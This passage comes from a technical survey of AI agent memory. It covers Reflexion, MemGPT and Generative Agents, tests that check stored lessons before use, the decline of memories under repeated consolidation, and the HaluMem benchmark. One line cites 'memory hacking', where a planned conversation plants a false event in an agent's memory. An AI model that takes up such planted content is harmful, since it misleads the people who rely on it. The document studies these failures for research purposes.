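The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than it did without memory. The additional task was another that involved examining a mug with a desk lamp. The agent had earlier tried to use objects without going to them, much like the agent in Shinn and colleagues' example. Once its prompt included the failed action and the game's reply, it looked for another lamp and solved the task in four attempts.

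On four HumanEval problems, the same approach solved one that had been unsolved but lost one that had been solved. All 18 lessons named the type of error, but the problem that stayed unsolved needed a better algorithm, and the one that became unsolved had lost a working algorithm. Using a program to extract errors is still a sensible first step for developers, since it takes little effort and leaves less for the model to make up.

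### Testing a lesson before storing it

Even a lesson based on real errors can recommend the wrong change. Several designs from 2026 therefore check each new lesson before storing it.

The easiest way to check a written lesson is to have a model read it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) uses one prompt to turn trajectories into rules and another to have a model act as a strict auditor of the memory. The auditor is told to keep out noise and common sense and admit only insightful, non-obvious lessons. A false lesson could pass that test if it were surprising. The rule-writing prompt also calls for strong, imperative language, so a false rule would sound as certain as a true one.

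*MemGuard* (2026) instead describes software that rejects any lesson that does not cite a passage in the trajectory as evidence. The software can store a doubtful lesson as provisional, with low confidence. In one example, an agent filtered a list on an administration page and then edited the first visible row, which was the wrong one. The system stored this as a provisional warning, not as instructions for future tasks. The mug lesson would probably pass the evidence check, because the trajectory shows the agent finding the mug before it looked for a lamp.

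A more direct test is to see what the lesson does to the agent's behaviour. Yin and colleagues' system, Anchor, returns to the decision that a lesson came from and runs the model on it twice, with the same prompt except for the lesson. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible action and applies two conditions:

- The lesson must change the probabilities by more than a set amount. Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues examined hardly changed them at all.
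- The change must go in the right direction. After a good decision, the lesson should make the same action more likely. After a bad one, it should make that action less likely or lead the model to prefer another.

With Qwen3.5-27B on new ALFWorld tasks, the second condition made most of the difference:

| Lessons stored | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.19% |
| All | 73.38% |
| Those that change the probabilities enough | 74.88% |
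| Those that also change them in the right direction | 96.27% |

In the failed mug attempt, the bad decision was to use the lamp from desk 2. Anchor would check whether the lesson makes the model less likely to do that. This would be a better test of the lesson than whether the next attempt succeeds, because it isolates the decision that went wrong.

Anchor still relies on the model to pick out the decisions that mattered and to judge whether each was good or bad. If the model had marked picking up the mug as the mistake, Anchor would favour lessons that discourage picking it up. On ALFWorld, Anchor also compares only the first token of each action, usually the verb. It could not distinguish "take mug" from "take tomato", so it might miss the error that Dixit and colleagues reported. Anchor also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not supply.

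A lesson that improves one decision may do harm elsewhere. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test for this by writing each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check the result. For the mug task, a hypothesis might be that whenever the agent needs to use a lamp, it should first go to where the lamp is, and that the lamp will then turn on.

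The system adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on three sets of cases:

1. Eight cases are ones where the lesson should help, such as other rooms with lamps.
2. Sixteen are chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad. One might be a task that mentions a lamp but only requires the agent to move it.
3. Sixteen are tasks that the agent can already solve, to check that the lesson does not spoil them.

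By default, the lesson must raise the score on the first set by at least 3 percentage points, cause failures in no more than 5% of the second, and lower the score on the third by no more than 1 point. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows when it applies and retests it. After storing a lesson, the system keeps recording violations and stops retrieving the lesson if there are too many.

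In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 that had helped enough on the first set of cases, because they did too much harm on the second set, which was meant to expose broad lessons. The rejected lessons caused failures in an average of 23% of the cases in the second set, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. When Tang and colleagues left out the second set, the share of harmful lessons in the store rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a language model's judgment lowered the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, from 39.8% to 36.7%.

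Passing these tests does not prove that a lesson is safe. A lesson that does harm in 17% of the cases it was not meant for still has about a 5% chance of passing sixteen such tests. The test cases also have to resemble the agent's later work, and each needs a reliable way to judge the result. Weak unit tests like those on MBPP would let bad lessons pass here too.

Testing a lesson on forty cases, with and without it, takes 80 runs, and the system may propose three lessons after each task. This much testing could be worthwhile for a company whose agent handles thousands of similar refund requests, since one bad rule about refunds might affect all of them. For a task that the agent will attempt only once more, a plain retry takes far fewer runs.

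## Why the three designs tested storage and reuse, not the truth of what was stored

MemGPT, Generative Agents and Reflexion measured whether memory improved an agent's answers or behaviour, but none systematically scored whether the stored entries were true.

| | MemGPT | Generative Agents | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem posed | Small context windows | Keeping characters believable over time | Learning from failure without training |
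| Source of entries | Human chat logs, Wikipedia, random identifiers, the model's own notes | Game software, the researchers' character descriptions, the model's plans, conversations and reflections | The model's account of its failed attempts |
| What was scored | Agreement with a correct answer, similarity to facts about a character | Believability, spread of news, new acquaintances, party attendance | Tasks solved |
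| How long memory lasted | Five chat sessions | Two game days | The retries of one task |
| Check on content | None | Some interview answers, against the memory stream | The agent's own unit tests, but not its lessons |

### Partial checks in the papers

Park and colleagues came closest to checking content when they searched the memory stream for support for what characters claimed to know. That check compares an answer with the stored memories, but finding out whether a memory is true would require comparing it with what happened. The difference hardly matters for simple observations, because the game's software writes them, but it matters more for reflections and for what characters tell one another.

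In one exchange printed in Generative Agents, a user posing as a reporter asks John who is running for office, and John replies that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. In another, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch. The two exchanges may come from different runs, or Tom may have changed his mind. John would pass the check either way, because it covered only whether a character had really heard that Sam was running. Reflections cite the memory entries they draw on, but nobody scored whether the conclusions followed from those entries.

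Shinn and colleagues counted two kinds of error. They sorted failed attempts at the household tasks by cause and found that the agent often believed it was holding an object it had never picked up. Without lessons, its hallucination rate levelled off at 22%, and lessons removed almost all of these cases. But these false beliefs arose during the attempts, and the researchers did not check the lessons for similar ones.

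Reflexion also reports results for the unit tests the agent wrote for itself. Across four sets of programming problems, between 37% and 59% of the programs that failed these tests were correct. These figures suggest how often the agent wrote a lesson after a correct program failed a test. They don't show how many lessons were false, since the agent could have worked out that the test was wrong.

Of the three papers, the MemGPT paper gives the least evidence on whether stored content is true. Packer and colleagues print a conversation in which the model updates a stored fact, but they did not test how reliably it does this. In their main test, the agent could search the original messages, so a false note in the working context would not necessarily have affected its answer. They also scored how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in each reply. They chose this measure because the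 replies were wordy, but it does not penalise false details the agent adds.

The MemGPT paper could have checked the notes in the working context fairly easily. Its dataset includes a description of each character, which the paper compared with MemGPT's opening messages. The same descriptions would have served as an answer key for many of the notes.

### Likely reasons

The three teams don't explain why they left the truth of entries untested, so most of what follows is inferred from their aims. Packer and colleagues wanted to give models with small windows "the illusion of an infinite context". They define consistency as agreement with what the user and the agent said earlier, so an agent that stores a user's mistake and faithfully repeats it counts as consistent. Shinn and colleagues wanted agents to learn by trial and error without costly training, and the number of tasks solved is the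 natural score for that. Park and colleagues say they scored believability because earlier work on simulated characters had used it as a central measure.

Much of the input was also true by construction. The people in MemGPT's chat logs were playing invented characters, so what they said about those characters could hardly be false. In the simulated town of Generative Agents, the researchers wrote a paragraph about each character, and the software split it at the semicolons to make the character's first memories.

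The model's output even determined some facts about the town. When Isabella makes espresso, the software prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state. The model outputs "brewing coffee", and the software sets the machine to that state in the game. Any character who then sees the machine records something true. By contrast, an assistant that guesses a user's parcel has been sent may store something false, because its guess has no effect on the parcel.

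Park and colleagues knew that stored information could become false. Each character has its own map of the town. Parts of the map can go out of date when the character leaves an area, and the software updates them when the character returns. The researchers did not measure how often these maps were wrong.

The cost of checking content probably mattered too, though less than one might expect. Judging outcomes takes one judgment per task, while checking content requires a correct record to compare with each entry. In Generative Agents, 25 characters reflected two or three times a day, so if each round produced five insights, they wrote about 500 to 750 reflections in two days. That is a lot to check by hand, but the study already had 100 raters, each with access to a character's entire memory stream. Paying them $15 an hour for about half an hour each cost roughly $750, much less than running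 the simulation.

Deciding what would count as a correct reflection on an invented character was a harder problem. Reflexion's lessons would have been easier to check because the software had a record of each failed attempt.

Finally, the runs were short, which gave errors little time to build up. Du credits the simulated town with "months of coherent social behavior", but the simulation ran for two game days. Du also observes that one wrong reflection does limited damage in a short-lived agent but could influence thousands of decisions in an agent that runs for weeks.

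Park and colleagues acknowledge the short timescale and call the robustness of their characters "largely unknown". One risk they name is "memory hacking", in which someone uses a carefully planned conversation to convince a character of an event that never happened. They leave tests of this to future research.

### Does a memory only have to be useful?

One defence of the three teams is that memory is a tool and should be judged by whether it helps the agent do better. Reflexion's mug lesson supports this, because its diagnosis was almost certainly wrong but the agent solved the task on the next attempt. Much of what agents store is also advice, such as "go to desk 1 first", which is neither true nor false.

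Saha also treats content as less important, concluding from experiments on coding agents that "Memory for agents is not a content problem". On this view, the hard part is getting an entry into the prompt at the right moment. But Saha supplied the facts for the test, so it could not have revealed problems with their accuracy.

The defence works best when an agent retries the same task and soon learns whether it succeeded. A false lesson then wastes one attempt before the agent can write a new one. But the feedback has to be accurate, and the agent has to respond to it, unlike the agent that kept writing lessons about a tomato when its task was to cool a mug.

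A good overall score can also hide bad entries. The three teams mostly compared agents with and without a whole type of memory, so the gains they report combine the effects of many entries. If nine entries each help an agent solve one more task and a tenth makes it fail three, the store still shows a net gain of six. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory research, describes this as an unsolved problem of credit assignment, in which a system has to work out which memories caused an improvement and which were merely present.

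#### Reuse on other tasks

Han and colleagues point out that a stored procedure usually leaves out the evidence that justified it. If a procedure worked only because of a quirk in the benchmark, the agent may still store it as a general skill. Suppose an agent learns to book meeting rooms in a test calendar with no other bookings. It stores a routine that never checks for clashes, and the routine succeeds in every similar test. In a real office, the routine would double-book rooms. Han and colleagues recommend testing procedures on varied tasks instead of near-copies of the original task, which would probably catch this.

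#### No feedback

If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user dislikes phone calls and suggests emails instead, the user may never correct the mistake. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with outdated knowledge, which often fails without any visible sign. A similarity search keeps finding the outdated information because its subject still matches the query.

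#### People who rely on the record

Shinn and colleagues suggest that people could monitor an agent's self-reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. Such monitoring would work only if the agent described its reasons and mistakes accurately. A developer who trusted the mug lesson would try to change the order in which the agent searches for objects, which was not the real fault.

Average scores also give little weight to rare, serious errors. In the peanut example, the assistant has recorded the sister's allergy as the user's own. If 99 of every 100 food requests are for the user herself, the assistant can answer all 99 acceptably. It would score almost the same as an assistant with a correct entry, although the remaining answer could put her sister in hospital. Du makes a related comparison between a medical triage agent, for which a missed allergy could be fatal, and a casual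 recipe recommender.

Checking whether an entry is true helps developers predict how it will perform on tasks they cannot yet run. One could argue that an entry that later causes harm was never useful, but developers may not be able to detect that harm before those tasks arise. A true entry may still not help, so developers also need to test for usefulness.

The defence is therefore reasonable for Reflexion as its designers tested it, and for characters in a game, but much weaker for a personal assistant. Packer and colleagues designed MemGPT with such assistants in mind, and they write of conversations that could last for months or even years.

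### How surveys in 2026 describe the shift towards quality

Luo and colleagues divide the development of agent memory into three stages:

- In storage, the system keeps records of what the agent observed and did, with as little change as possible.
- In reflection, it evaluates or corrects a record and stores the result. They write this as m′ = F(τ | φ), where τ is one trajectory, φ is the set of criteria for judging it and m′ is the new entry.
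- In experience, it draws general rules from a group of similar trajectories. The rules must be much shorter than the trajectories they came from.

They place MemGPT and Generative Agents mainly under storage, and Reflexion under reflection. They say researchers moved beyond storage because it does nothing about the quality of the raw records, which mix successes with hallucinations, faulty reasoning and failed attempts.

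The stages help sort designs, but they don't form a strict timeline. Reflexion appeared seven months before MemGPT, and Luo and colleagues note that a later stage does not fully replace an earlier one. Generative Agents also doesn't fit neatly into the storage stage, because its characters draw general conclusions from several observations.

An entry can meet the definition of either later stage without being true. The criteria φ could require only that the task succeeded, and a false rule can be as short as a true one. Luo and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that when a model reflects using only its own knowledge, its conclusions may not match the facts. They describe systems that use results from the environment to reduce this risk.

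They also treat it as an advantage that a stored reflection no longer depends on the original trajectory, because this removes noise. But the trajectory may be the only evidence anyone could use to check the reflection. A designer who cares about truth therefore has good reason to keep an accurate record of an attempt, even if the attempt failed.

Other surveys separate usefulness from truth more clearly. Du lists them as different goals and warns that outdated or invented memories "can be worse than no recall at all". Du also proposes measuring memory quality separately from task success, for example by counting contradictions and outdated entries. Counting contradictions could still miss a false entry if nothing else in the store contradicts it. Han and colleagues add a false-memory rate, which measures how often a model claims to remember interactions that never took place.

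Not all researchers have changed their emphasis. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* treats "real utility" in long, changing tasks as the field's central challenge. Luo and colleagues find that most benchmarks still test the storage and retrieval of fixed information. Some researchers now examine the stored entries directly. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) diagnoses failures in what four systems had stored and cites separate studies of errors from repeated consolidation, outdated knowledge and conflicting memories.

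## Merging and rewriting memories over time

Reflexion keeps its lessons only while the agent is retrying one task, so they don't accumulate. An agent that saved a 100-token lesson after each of 50 tasks a day would have 1.8 million tokens of lessons after a year, more than a million-token context window can hold. Retrieval can pick out a few of them, but many will repeat one another, and a search about a candle may miss a lesson about a mug even if the same advice applies. Designers therefore have a model rewrite many entries into fewer, more general ones, which is called consolidation. MemGPT similarly condenses old messages into a running summary.

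### How systems after Reflexion condense their records

Five well-known systems differ mainly in what they store and in how much of the store each update can change.

- ExpeL keeps one list of rules for all tasks. In the design by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, the model compares a failed attempt with a successful one, or looks for patterns in several successes, and then adds, edits, upvotes or downvotes rules. A new rule starts with a count of 2, and the software removes it if the count falls to 0.
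- Agent Workflow Memory stores routines for websites. After an attempt that a model judges successful, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, have the agent extract the reusable steps and replace specifics such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single document of tips and code. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, have a model write out a new version of the whole document after each question, without seeing the correct answer.
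- ACE keeps a "playbook" of separate, numbered items, each with counts of how often it helped or did harm. In the system by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, one model draws lessons from an attempt, another turns them into a few new items, and ordinary code adds these to the playbook.
- Voyager, which plays Minecraft, stores its skills as program code. It keeps skills that it has verified and retrieves them as it explores, according to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026).

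Voyager can check a skill by running its code and observing the result, which isn't possible with a rule such as "plan ahead". It can also add a new skill without having a model reword the old ones.

Rewording memories is riskiest when one update can replace all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. By step 60, the memory document had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory at all. Suzgun and colleagues had noticed a related fault: the model wrote a note such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the content.

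ACE prevents this kind of collapse because the model never rewrites the full playbook. With ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.5%, although ACE learned only from signals such as whether the agent's code ran. ACE can still store bad advice. When ACE had neither correct answers nor a program's output to learn from, the model's accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

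Condensed experience can help on new tasks. Using workflows condensed from experience, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of WebArena's website tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written routines. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turned Reflexion-style lessons from 60 ALFWorld tasks into shared rules. With these rules, the agent solved 87.8% of 74 other tasks in one attempt each. Reflexion reached 86.9%, but only after six rounds on those same tasks. When the software also blocked actions that broke set rules, the agent's success rate rose to 91.4%. ALFWorld's tasks are very similar, so rules should transfer more easily there than in most jobs.

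### Memory that gets worse with more experience

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps updating the same memory for a long time, which the results above don't show. In most of their experiments, the memory was built from records of successful attempts or correct solutions, which should have been useful. They compared consolidating all the records in one pass with streamed consolidation, in which the model updates its memory after each new record or small batch.

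On the shopping benchmark WebShop, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 64% of 50 new tasks when given workflows built from 8 examples with the Agent Workflow Memory method. With workflows from 128 examples, it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no memory. The unmerged records stayed useful as their number grew, so the examples did not cause the drop.

One experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers showed it each puzzle with the correct solution and had it update its memory, then repeated the whole set. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate and its main text gives 54% as the success rate, but the figure and the appendix both support 10 out of 19.

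One of their published memories shows how this can happen. After ten passes through 19 puzzles of six types, the memory held a single entry, which described how to find a large frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, the model wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the memory, it treated the coloured object as a frame, erased everything outside it and failed all ten.

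#### How large the loss is

The fall from 100% to 53% probably overstates the damage. If researchers choose puzzles because a model has solved them, some successes will have been lucky, and the model would fail a few on a second try even without memory. The larger follow-up experiment suggests this matters. It covered 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory, with ten runs per condition. Average accuracy without memory was 58.5%. If the 33 include the original 19, the model can't have solved all 19 every time, because the average would then have been at least 79%.

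The follow-up makes a fairer comparison and still shows a large loss, with accuracy falling from 55.1% after one round of consolidation to 38.5% after ten. With the ten-round memory, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand times, so the memory must have been keeping the model from finding solutions it could otherwise find.

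#### Stronger models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four recent models freely inspect, revise and delete entries in their own memory through OpenCode, a coding agent. They tested the models on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
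| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Each peak is the best of several scores and therefore partly luck, so the declines look somewhat steeper than they were. At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still solved four more puzzles than it did without memory, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only after 32 steps, when it peaked, would have concluded that its memory was working.

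Padding prompts with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so prompt length doesn't explain the decline.

### Three ways that merging goes wrong

#### Grouping unlike cases

A model has to group related records before it can draw a rule from them. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to condense every puzzle as soon as it arrived, and it combined features of three types of puzzle in one entry, although no type in the set had all three. The entry was for puzzles about objects inside a frame. It also described looking for an object of the same shape outside the frame, which came from a second type, and marking the centre of the inner object in the outer one's colour, which came from a third.

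The model could tell the six types apart once it had seen enough examples. When it was free to keep original examples, its store eventually contained all six types, but only after 568 examples. A system that consolidates after every few examples makes the model merge examples long before then.

#### Removing the conditions from a rule

A rule also needs to include when it applies. In a test on ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-5.4 first condensed 768 successful attempts into ten tips. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times as it received more successful attempts. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries recommended always lighting the target object with the desk lamp. That advice is right for tasks such as examining a mug under a lamp, which made up 8 of the 48 test tasks, but pointless for the rest. The memory had also lost an earlier tip that the agent can cool or clean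 an object while still holding it.

ExpeL's voting did not prevent this kind of drift. In another ALFWorld run, the top rule began as specific advice on examining one object with another. After many edits it read "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which doesn't help the agent choose an action. It had 99 votes, because ExpeL adds a vote for every edit and keeps the old votes even when the edit gives the rule a new meaning. A rule can therefore have a high count only because the model has rewritten it often.

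A workflow that leaves out necessary conditions can measurably reduce an agent's success. GPT-5.4 mini wrote eight workflows from 128 successful WebShop purchases. The last was to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable" or setting a point at which to stop. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted that workflow, GPT-5.4 mini's successes rose from 7 to 14 in 50 tasks, and its clicks to another page fell from 421 to 181. GPT-5 mini's successes rose from 18 to 23. They ran each setup only once, but the drop in page clicks makes the workflow a convincing explanation for the lower scores. Every purchase behind the workflow had been correct, so checking the source records for errors would not have caught the problem.

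#### Fitting a narrow stream too closely

If the examples are all alike, the model may record their accidental features as part of the rule. In one experiment, the model repeatedly received puzzles of a single type. It still solved exact repeats, but its accuracy collapsed on simple variations. ACE wrote similarly narrow notes on ALFWorld. One applies only when the agent has to cool a mug in the fridge and put it in a cabinet that is already open. Such a note is accurate but will rarely be useful, and it takes up room in every prompt that includes it.

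### Which part of an update does the damage

A model that consolidates its memory as examples arrive can lose information when it first condenses a record, when it reads its own earlier entries while writing new ones, and when it rewrites those entries. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. The model updated its memory after every example. After 400 steps, they tested it on 50 unseen puzzles of the same types.

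| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| No consolidation: correct solutions kept as they were | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%. Banning rewrites raised the score by about 7 points, and also hiding the existing entries raised it by another 20, so the table only partly supports Zhang, Lin and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. The three restricted versions seem to have been run only once each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. When the model updated its memory after every eight examples, hiding the entries gave no advantage.

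Earlier entries influence later ones, which helps to explain why a stream does worse than a single pass. If the model misreads the first few puzzles, it interprets the next ones with its mistaken rule already in memory. Small losses also add up. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has a 98% chance of surviving a single pass but only about a 2% chance of surviving 190 rewrites (ten rounds of 19 puzzles), unless a later example restores it.

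A better prompt can limit the harm from a damaged memory. Accuracy with such a memory rose from 47.9% to 66.3% after an automatic search for better instructions. The winning prompt instructed the model to treat the memory as a tentative hint and ignore it when the examples conflicted with it, so much of the improvement came from relying less on the memory.

### The case for condensing

Consolidation worked much better when the model processed everything at once than when it processed a stream. In the main experiment on the 19 puzzles, accuracy after one-pass consolidation stayed at 100% according to the paper's figure, but was 18 out of 19 according to its appendix. Over ten repeat runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for streaming, so even one-pass consolidation lost some accuracy.

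The ALFWorld tips are stronger evidence for condensing. Qwen3.5-27B solved 19 of 48 tasks without memory and 41 with ten tips that GPT-5.4 wrote in a single pass. After GPT-5 nano had rewritten the tips 200 times, Qwen solved only 22, so the rewrites removed most of the benefit. This may be partly because GPT-5 nano is a weaker model than GPT-5.4.

Agents sometimes do better with condensed memories than with the records they came from. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of the records. Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% with a version of ACE that had access to correct answers, compared with 73% with all the records. With 100 test tasks, these leads amount to three or four tasks. On ALFWorld, all three models tested did better with the records. The researchers had already condensed each attempt into a summary to make these records, so the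 comparison is about merging several attempts and doesn't show that agents should keep every word.

For some tasks, storing one general method helps more than storing many examples. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles without memory and 99% with Suzgun and colleagues' cheatsheet, after it had stored a short program that tries every combination. When the software instead retrieved similar past puzzles and their answers, GPT-4o solved 6%. But most work is more varied than this test, where a single program could solve every puzzle.

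A long history can also lower accuracy. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0% with the cheatsheet and 26.7% with all its previous questions and answers in the prompt. It scored 36.7% with the same instructions and an empty cheatsheet, so the cheatsheet's contents added about 13 points, or four problems, while the full history lowered the score by 10 points. The answers in that history were the model's own, and many were wrong, whereas the puzzle experiments used correct solutions.

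Repeated consolidation can generalize a lesson without degrading it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld memory about using a desk lamp. It began as one concrete action, gained support from tasks with other objects, and ended as a general instruction that no longer listed the objects. The memory of a routine task with a remote control was reduced to an item in a list of finished tasks and then lost its details. A designer would want both results, but they come from a single run and don't show how often consolidation goes this well.

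Keeping every entry also causes problems. When GPT-5.4 could add entries but not see the existing ones, it could not avoid duplicates. With updates after every eight examples, it stored nearly five times as many entries as when it could see them, and they eventually overflowed the context window. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in published systems. ReasoningBank, which saves the reasoning from each attempt, grows quickly and adds many tokens to the prompt, whereas Agent Workflow Memory grows with the variety of routines and stays compact.

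### Training a model to consolidate

The systems above rely on general-purpose models with instructions on how to condense. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMem*, instead train a model for the job. The agent's final answers don't show which of many updates was at fault, so TrustMem scores each update:

1. The model reads the next piece of a document or conversation, along with the memory so far, and proposes several alternative sets of edits. Each edit writes, revises or removes an entry.
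2. A second language model, which the training does not change, scores each set from 0 to 1. It checks whether the edits cover the important new information, leave valid old entries intact, and add only what the new text or the existing memory supports.
3. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is large enough, training makes the model more likely to produce the best set and less likely to produce the worst.

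Training also rewards the model for correct answers to later questions, for edits that the software can carry out and for specific content. A further reward favours a compact memory:

compactness = 1 − (length of final memory / length of all the text read)

If the model condenses 10,000 tokens of conversation into 1,000, it gets a compactness reward of 0.9. An empty memory would earn the highest compactness reward, so the system needs the other rewards to balance this one.

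Yang and colleagues found that TrustMem reduced omissions by 40.1%, corruption of facts by 79.1% and unsupported additions by 50.0%, each compared with the best competing system for that kind of error. In one example of corruption, an earlier system stored an entry that placed Voltaire in the 17th century when the source had the 18th. On one set of tests, TrustMem averaged 66.3 points, compared with 61.9 for the next best memory system and 58.8 for a model with the full text in its prompt.

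These tests involved documents, conversations and classification, so they don't show whether the training would prevent the decline that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in lessons from tasks. The checks can also let a false addition through if the existing memory supports it. An assistant might wrongly store that the user is allergic to peanuts. If it then adds "User needs nut-free snacks on hikes", the second model could accept this as well supported, and the store would contain two false entries.

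### Choices for a designer

The puzzle results are a good reason to keep the original records, even if the agent normally reads only a condensed version. ExpeL supplies both its general rules and the most similar successful attempts. If a rule turns out to be wrong, a developer who has the original records can consolidate them again in one pass, which should work better than editing the damaged memory again.

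Consolidation should also combine only records of the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues run Agent Workflow Memory separately for each website, and *MAGNET* (2026) groups tasks with similar instructions before extracting workflows from them. In the ALFWorld experiments, consolidating each type of task separately produced a better memory than consolidating them all together. Tasks with similar wording can still differ in kind, since "heat the mug" and "cool the mug" have close embeddings but require different appliances.

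Fewer, larger updates seem to do less damage. After 400 steps, GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 43.2% when it had to consolidate after every puzzle and 59.0% when it had to do so after every 32. Accuracy was higher with the original solutions, at 76.6%. Letting the model decide when to consolidate raised the ten-run average from 43.2% to 49.0% with single-puzzle updates, but lowered it from 59.0% to 55.4% with batches of 32. These results are less promising than the doubling of accuracy reported in the paper's abstract. A fixed schedule of infrequent updates is simpler and may work just as well.

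Developers should regularly run the same tasks with the current memory, an older copy and no memory. If the agent does best with the older copy, they can go back to it. If it does best without memory, they should turn memory off until they find the entries that hurt performance.

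## Keeping memories accurate, current and traceable

Comparing an agent's current memory with an older copy can show that the memory has got worse, but not which entries are responsible. An entry may have been false from the start, have gone out of date, or have no traceable source. The peanut entry, which records the sister's allergy as the user's own, can have all three problems.

### Entries that were wrong when written

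*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separately scores how well a memory system writes entries, updates them and answers questions from them. The researchers generated profiles and life events for 20 invented users, then had a model write long conversations between each user and an assistant based on those events. This gave them a list of 14,948 items that a memory system should store, including 3,122 changes to earlier facts. The scripted assistant also makes false remarks about the user that the user neither confirms nor denies, which a good system should not store. Human annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

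The tests run after each session:

- Extraction compares the new entries with the list, to find what the system missed and what it got wrong.
- Updating checks whether the store holds the new version of a fact that has changed.
- Answering has GPT-4o reply to questions, 3,467 in all, using the 20 entries that best match each one.

GPT-4o also judged the results. These are the scores on the shorter dataset, which has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user:

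| System | Listed facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |

Most of Mem0's errors were in entries it didn't need to store. Of its 16,291 entries, the 10,556 that matched a listed fact were 86% accurate. By calculation, the other 5,735 were only about 14% accurate. Storing less would not fully solve the problem, because a system can ignore false remarks simply by storing little. Memobase ignored 81% of the assistant's false remarks, compared with 57% for Mem0, but it also missed most of the true facts.

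The longer dataset adds unrelated questions about science, history and mathematics to bring each user's history to a million tokens. On this dataset, Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the listed facts, and its share of correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. The share of answers with false information hardly changed (19% to 17%), but the share of questions left unanswered for lack of a memory rose from 28% to 55%. Missing memories seem to have caused unanswered questions more than false answers.

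Chen and colleagues conclude that early errors carry through to later steps. They attribute missed updates mainly to information that was never stored. If a system has no record of a user's old job, for example, it has nothing to update when she is promoted. Results in *DeltaMem* (2026) suggest this is only part of the reason. LightMem had a better extraction score than Mem0 (70.8 against 57.3) but made only 7.4% of the updates correctly, so a system also needs a reliable way to find and change the old entry.

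The link between memory errors and wrong answers is less clear. The researchers compared whole systems and did not trace individual errors from one step to the next. Zep made nearly twice as many correct updates as Mem0 but answered only about 2% more of the questions correctly, perhaps because only 180 questions were about changed facts. Each HaluMem question is also asked in the session that first makes it answerable, as *Route to Remember* (2026) points out, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an entry is still there months later.

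#### Checking before storing

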